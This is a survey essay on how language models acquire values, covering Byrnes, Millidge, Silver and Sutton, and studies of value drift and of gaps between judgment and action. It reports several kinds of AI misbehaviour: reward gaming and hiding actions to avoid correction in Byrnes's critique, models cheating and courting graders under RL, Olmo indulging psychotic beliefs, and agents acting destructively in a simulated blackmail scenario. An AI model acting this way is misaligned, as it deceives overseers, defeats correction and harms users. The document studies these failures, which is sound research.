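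Byrnes also thinks people imitate differently from language models. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that pretraining turns an observation directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a". But someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns only that queueing gets you ice cream, and still needs a reason to join him. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. Byrnes concludes that people copy others because they want to, and traces that desire to rewards built into the brain.

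The most important of these for morality is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. Tom feels good when his friend is pleased with him and bad when she is angry. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain also produces this reward when Tom only imagines what she would think, so he can take pride in keeping a promise that nobody will check. Most artificial reward functions have nothing like this. If a designer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice.

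Byrnes points to sociopaths, who can understand what other people think and feel without caring about it. The two patients with early brain damage might support his view, though their injuries could also have interfered with learning in other ways. Byrnes admits nobody knows in detail how such a reward works in the brain.

If Byrnes is right, Nora can learn from books because she was born wanting approval and can imagine how a disappointed friend would see her. A language model has no such reward, but it copies people who have it. He therefore accepts the apparent kindness of today's models as some evidence that they are safe. He takes no position on whether that kindness would persist in much more capable language models, partly because he expects the most powerful future systems to be a different kind of AI.

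### Values as concepts learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks language plays a much larger part in human values. His account, which he calls speculative, has four steps:

1. The brain learns to predict what it sees and hears, including speech, much as a language model learns to predict text. People talk about fairness and cruelty constantly, so a child forms concepts of them.
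2. Concepts that often occur together end up close together in the brain's representation of the world. A new idea that keeps appearing beside things a person likes becomes more likeable too.
3. Praise and punishment attach reward to some of these concepts, and the person begins to act on them.
4. Once people have enough food and shelter, their basic drives leave many choices open. They then ask what they should do, and their culture has already supplied most of the answer.

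This would explain why people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book, and why they hold values that contradict each other. It would also explain why people who hold one political opinion tend to hold others with no logical connection to it, since they keep hearing those opinions praised together.

Millidge expects a model trained on human writing to form human-like concepts of value without special effort, and to form better ones as it becomes more capable. He sees making RL attach to the right concepts as the harder problem. He noticed that an early version of ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that raters had scored such songs, and suggested that the model had generalised from its other feedback to a whole political outlook. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not published the feedback.

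On this account, Nora's reading gives her most of what she needs, and a little praise could supply the rest. A machine might even learn values from text more purely than a person can, because people's basic drives often conflict with the values they profess, and developers don't have to build those drives into a model.

When Millidge published his account, Byrnes replied that the wish to impress one's friends is as basic as the wish to eat, and persists even when people have plenty of food. Millidge agreed that social status is directly rewarding, but said that what earns a person status depends on their culture. The two views are therefore fairly close for human adults, since in both an innate drive motivates people and language shapes much of what they pursue. They differ more about learners with no such drive. Byrnes would expect one to know every norm without following any for its own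 sake, unless it copied people who do. Millidge thinks artificial rewards might make it care about norms, and says the evidence so far is encouraging but preliminary.

### Experience as a correction to text

Silver and Sutton worry that a learner who relies on people's words will inherit their mistakes. They suggest that an AI that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and that one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. A system that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

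Their examples come from science, but the argument extends to morality. A model that had read only what slave owners wrote might see little wrong with slavery. It could discover its mistake without owning slaves or being enslaved, by reading what former slaves wrote about their lives. In morality, a learner can often correct one person's testimony with another's.

Silver and Sutton propose building rewards from measurements. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a score, and gradually adjust the formula according to the user's satisfaction. They expect such a system to notice when it causes distress and change its behaviour. People could also correct a bad reward before it did much damage, though Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. A model would then start with the values it learned from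 text and revise them through experience.

Byrnes objects that a system could raise the step count by fixing the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Developers who catch a trick like this can change the reward and train again. He thinks this will stop working once a system can foresee corrections and plan to avoid them, for example by hiding what it is doing. Such a system would behave kindly only as long as doing so increased its reward.

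Silver and Sutton think that learning from text limits models and that experience can raise that limit, while Byrnes thinks any decency models have comes from text. The training experiments give each side some support. Rewards have taught models to cheat and to pay attention to their graders, but shopping assistants served people better when raters saw a simulated outcome before rating them. These systems were all far less capable than the ones Byrnes fears.

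### Following values through training

A less ambitious question is when a model's opinions change during ordinary training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models with three to eight billion weights. They chose 550 questions on 11 topics from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At many points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic and measured how far the averages moved.

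Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' values quickly. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Both datasets are used to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration. The older chatbot in WildChat often declined to take sides, and the new model seems to have learned to do the same.

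The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods. PPO is the usual RL method in RLHF, DPO is a form of offline training, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points.

| Preference pairs and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
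|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pairs, abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Standard pairs, immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Standard pairs, climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Contrasting pairs, immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of the standard pairs as minimal. That description is fair for abortion, but a shift of 20 or 27 points on climate change is noticeable. They found that the better and worse answers in these collections usually took the same side and differed only in style or tone, so the pairs contained little information about values.

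To test this explanation, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked the supportive answers as better. The last row of the table shows the result for immigration. When they marked the opposing answers as better instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because SFT had left it with little tendency to oppose immigration. DPO was better at strengthening a view the model already leaned towards than at reversing one.

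PPO is the only one of these methods in which the model learns from its own behaviour, and it hardly changed the model's stances, even with the contrasting pairs. But the usual penalty for drift limited this change, and the stances moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty, so the result doesn't show that learning from feedback can't change values. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed their models' conduct across many areas by using RL to reward honesty and similar traits.

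#### A model whose data is public

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published every stage and all the training data. They used 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without saying so. A second model judged how far each answer favoured either value. From the results, the researchers gave each value i a score sᵢ by assuming that

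P(i wins against j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A value that scores one point more than another therefore wins about 73% of the time.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most during SFT, which taught it to follow instructions, and during DPO, which came next. SFT raised values connected with safety, such as sensitivity to trauma and concern for what suits a child's age. Its data included examples meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. DPO then lowered these values and raised others, such as luxury and the pursuit of goals, so the finished model gave safety little priority. After DPO, the model also went along with a user's psychotic beliefs. RL came last and changed the ranking least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

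Much of this apparent change in values was a change in how often Olmo refused. Under the scoring rules, the answer that most favoured a cautious value was often a refusal, so a model that refused more scored higher on many values at once. Sun and colleagues predicted the changes during DPO fairly well from the data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but they suspect their method mainly detected the tendency to refuse. When they wrote new questions that didn't invite refusal, many of the values still rose and fell together. A general caution may underlie these values, so the model may have far fewer than 265 separate ones.

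DPO changed Olmo much more than standard preference training changed most of Bhatia's models. The two studies used different preference pairs and measures, and Bhatia's experiment shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Both studies found large changes during SFT.

#### What pretraining leaves behind

Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out, and other work suggests that it has a lasting effect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* uses a psychological theory that treats a polite remark as a compromise between the speaker's competing aims, such as being honest and being kind about a friend's terrible poem. Models changed how they balanced such aims mostly at the beginning of RL. The choice of starting model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback or training method.

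Pretraining can also affect the feedback itself, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the single words that reward models built on different language models score most highly. By the end of training, the highest-scoring words included "Wonder" and "Possibility" for a reward model built on Gemma, and "LOVE" and "LIFE" for one built on Llama. A model trained on such scores may be learning, through reward, something that another model learned from text.

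A stance a model learns on one set of questions may also be weaker on others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On questions connected with party politics, the strength of a model's preference for one side averaged about 35 on the paper's measure when training had covered the question, and 19 to 26 when it hadn't.

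These findings fit Byrnes's claim that models owe most of their character to imitation and Millidge's account equally well, since on both views a model gets its opinions from the text it was trained on. They don't show whether experience would have produced better opinions, because none of these models learned from the effects of its answers on anybody. Frontier models may also differ, since they are much larger and their developers use far more RL.

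Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't distinguish a model that opposes immigration for economic reasons from one that opposes it for cultural reasons, though the values behind the two answers differ. These studies also measured only the opinions that models wrote down.

### Saying and doing

Psychologists have long known that people's moral judgments don't reliably predict their actions. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980, and the relation between judgment and action has been a central problem in moral psychology ever since. A gap between a model's words and its actions therefore doesn't by itself show that learning from text is worse than learning the way people do.

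*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave people and language models a standard 40-question questionnaire about their values and asked them to choose what to do in concrete scenarios. For both groups, the questionnaire answers corresponded only modestly to the choices. If this holds for promises, Nora and Tom might both rate loyalty highly, and their ratings would be a poor way to predict which of them turns up on Saturday.

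Using a questionnaire also means assuming that a model's answers describe that model in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this by comparing what models said about their own behaviour with what they did and with what other models did. It concluded that models have a general theory of how AIs behave and little special knowledge of themselves. A model that writes "I would keep the promise" may be right only because most AI assistants would. Some earlier studies found persistent gaps between such statements and behaviour, while others found that stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings.

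Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values that models stated with the dialogue they wrote when responding. The two often failed to match, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't guide the response. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training a model on responses that explained their ethical reasons did improve its conduct, but asking an existing model to explain itself may do much less.

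A model can also express a value in one judgment and fail to apply it in the next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) follows models through a series of medical judgments, from how responsible people are for their behaviour, to how far that behaviour caused a disease, to who should receive care. A model might say that a smoker deserves little blame and still put him at the bottom of the waiting list, which a test of blame judgments alone would not detect.

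#### Matching a judgment with an action

The wording of a question can change what it measures. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents the same situation and asks separately "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" It also asks what people would do, since a model might answer the second question by predicting how people ordinarily behave. But the answer to "Do you report?" is only a stated intention, because the model can say yes without reporting anyone.

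*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) also records an action. Each scenario has two versions. In the first, the model is an observer and judges whether an action is right. In the second, it is the agent and has to choose what to do. For example, the model might judge whether an assistant may hide a missed deadline from a client, and then be put in charge of the client's account itself. There is a gap between its judgment and its action if it does what it has just called wrong.

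The two versions have to be compared case by case, because averages can miss contradictions. Suppose a model condemns hiding the truth in 80 scenarios out of 100 and hides it in 20. The model is consistent if those are the 20 scenarios where it saw nothing wrong with doing so, but if they are among the 80, it acted against its judgment in a quarter of the cases it condemned. The study also separates refusals from actions, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model would follow its judgment.

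Using the model's own judgment as the standard avoids arguments about which moral theory is correct, but a model with terrible values could get a perfect score by acting on them. The test measures whether a value guides conduct, so somebody still has to decide whether the value is good.

#### When the right choice costs something

A model has little reason to abandon its values when it loses nothing by keeping them. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping them can mean earning fewer points. Backmann and colleagues (2025) put models into social dilemmas of this sort and varied the pressure on them. We learn little from a result at a single level of pressure. If a model keeps its word when breaking it would earn one extra point but not when it would earn ten, one test could accurately classify it as honest and another as dishonest.

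Points in a game are a weaker temptation than a task that a model is trying to finish. *Principled Under Pressure* mentions 2024 research in which models were better at answering questions about privacy than at respecting it when acting as agents. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply once models act autonomously. In simulated companies, including the one in the blackmail scenario, models that scored well on tests of moral judgment have acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others put social pressure on them.

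#### Which stage causes the gap

A gap between a finished model's stated values and its actions has several possible explanations. Pretraining text is full of people who know better and do the wrong thing anyway, so a model that imitates people could learn the gap along with the values. This would fit the finding that people and models show similar gaps on the questionnaire. SFT may also have taught the model to talk about right and wrong but not to act on it, which is close to what Anthropic's researchers concluded about the blackmail. Or RL could have rewarded finishing the task without changing the model's opinions, just as Olmo's ranking of values stayed the same when its RL rewarded only checkable answers.

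To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to run both halves of the test on versions of one model saved at every stage of training. If the judgments became firm during SFT and the actions got worse during RL, reward would be the likely cause. If the gap already existed when the model first learned to answer questions, the text would be the likely cause. *Principled Under Pressure* attributes the difference to post-training, but that covers everything after pretraining, including both copying answers and learning from rewards.
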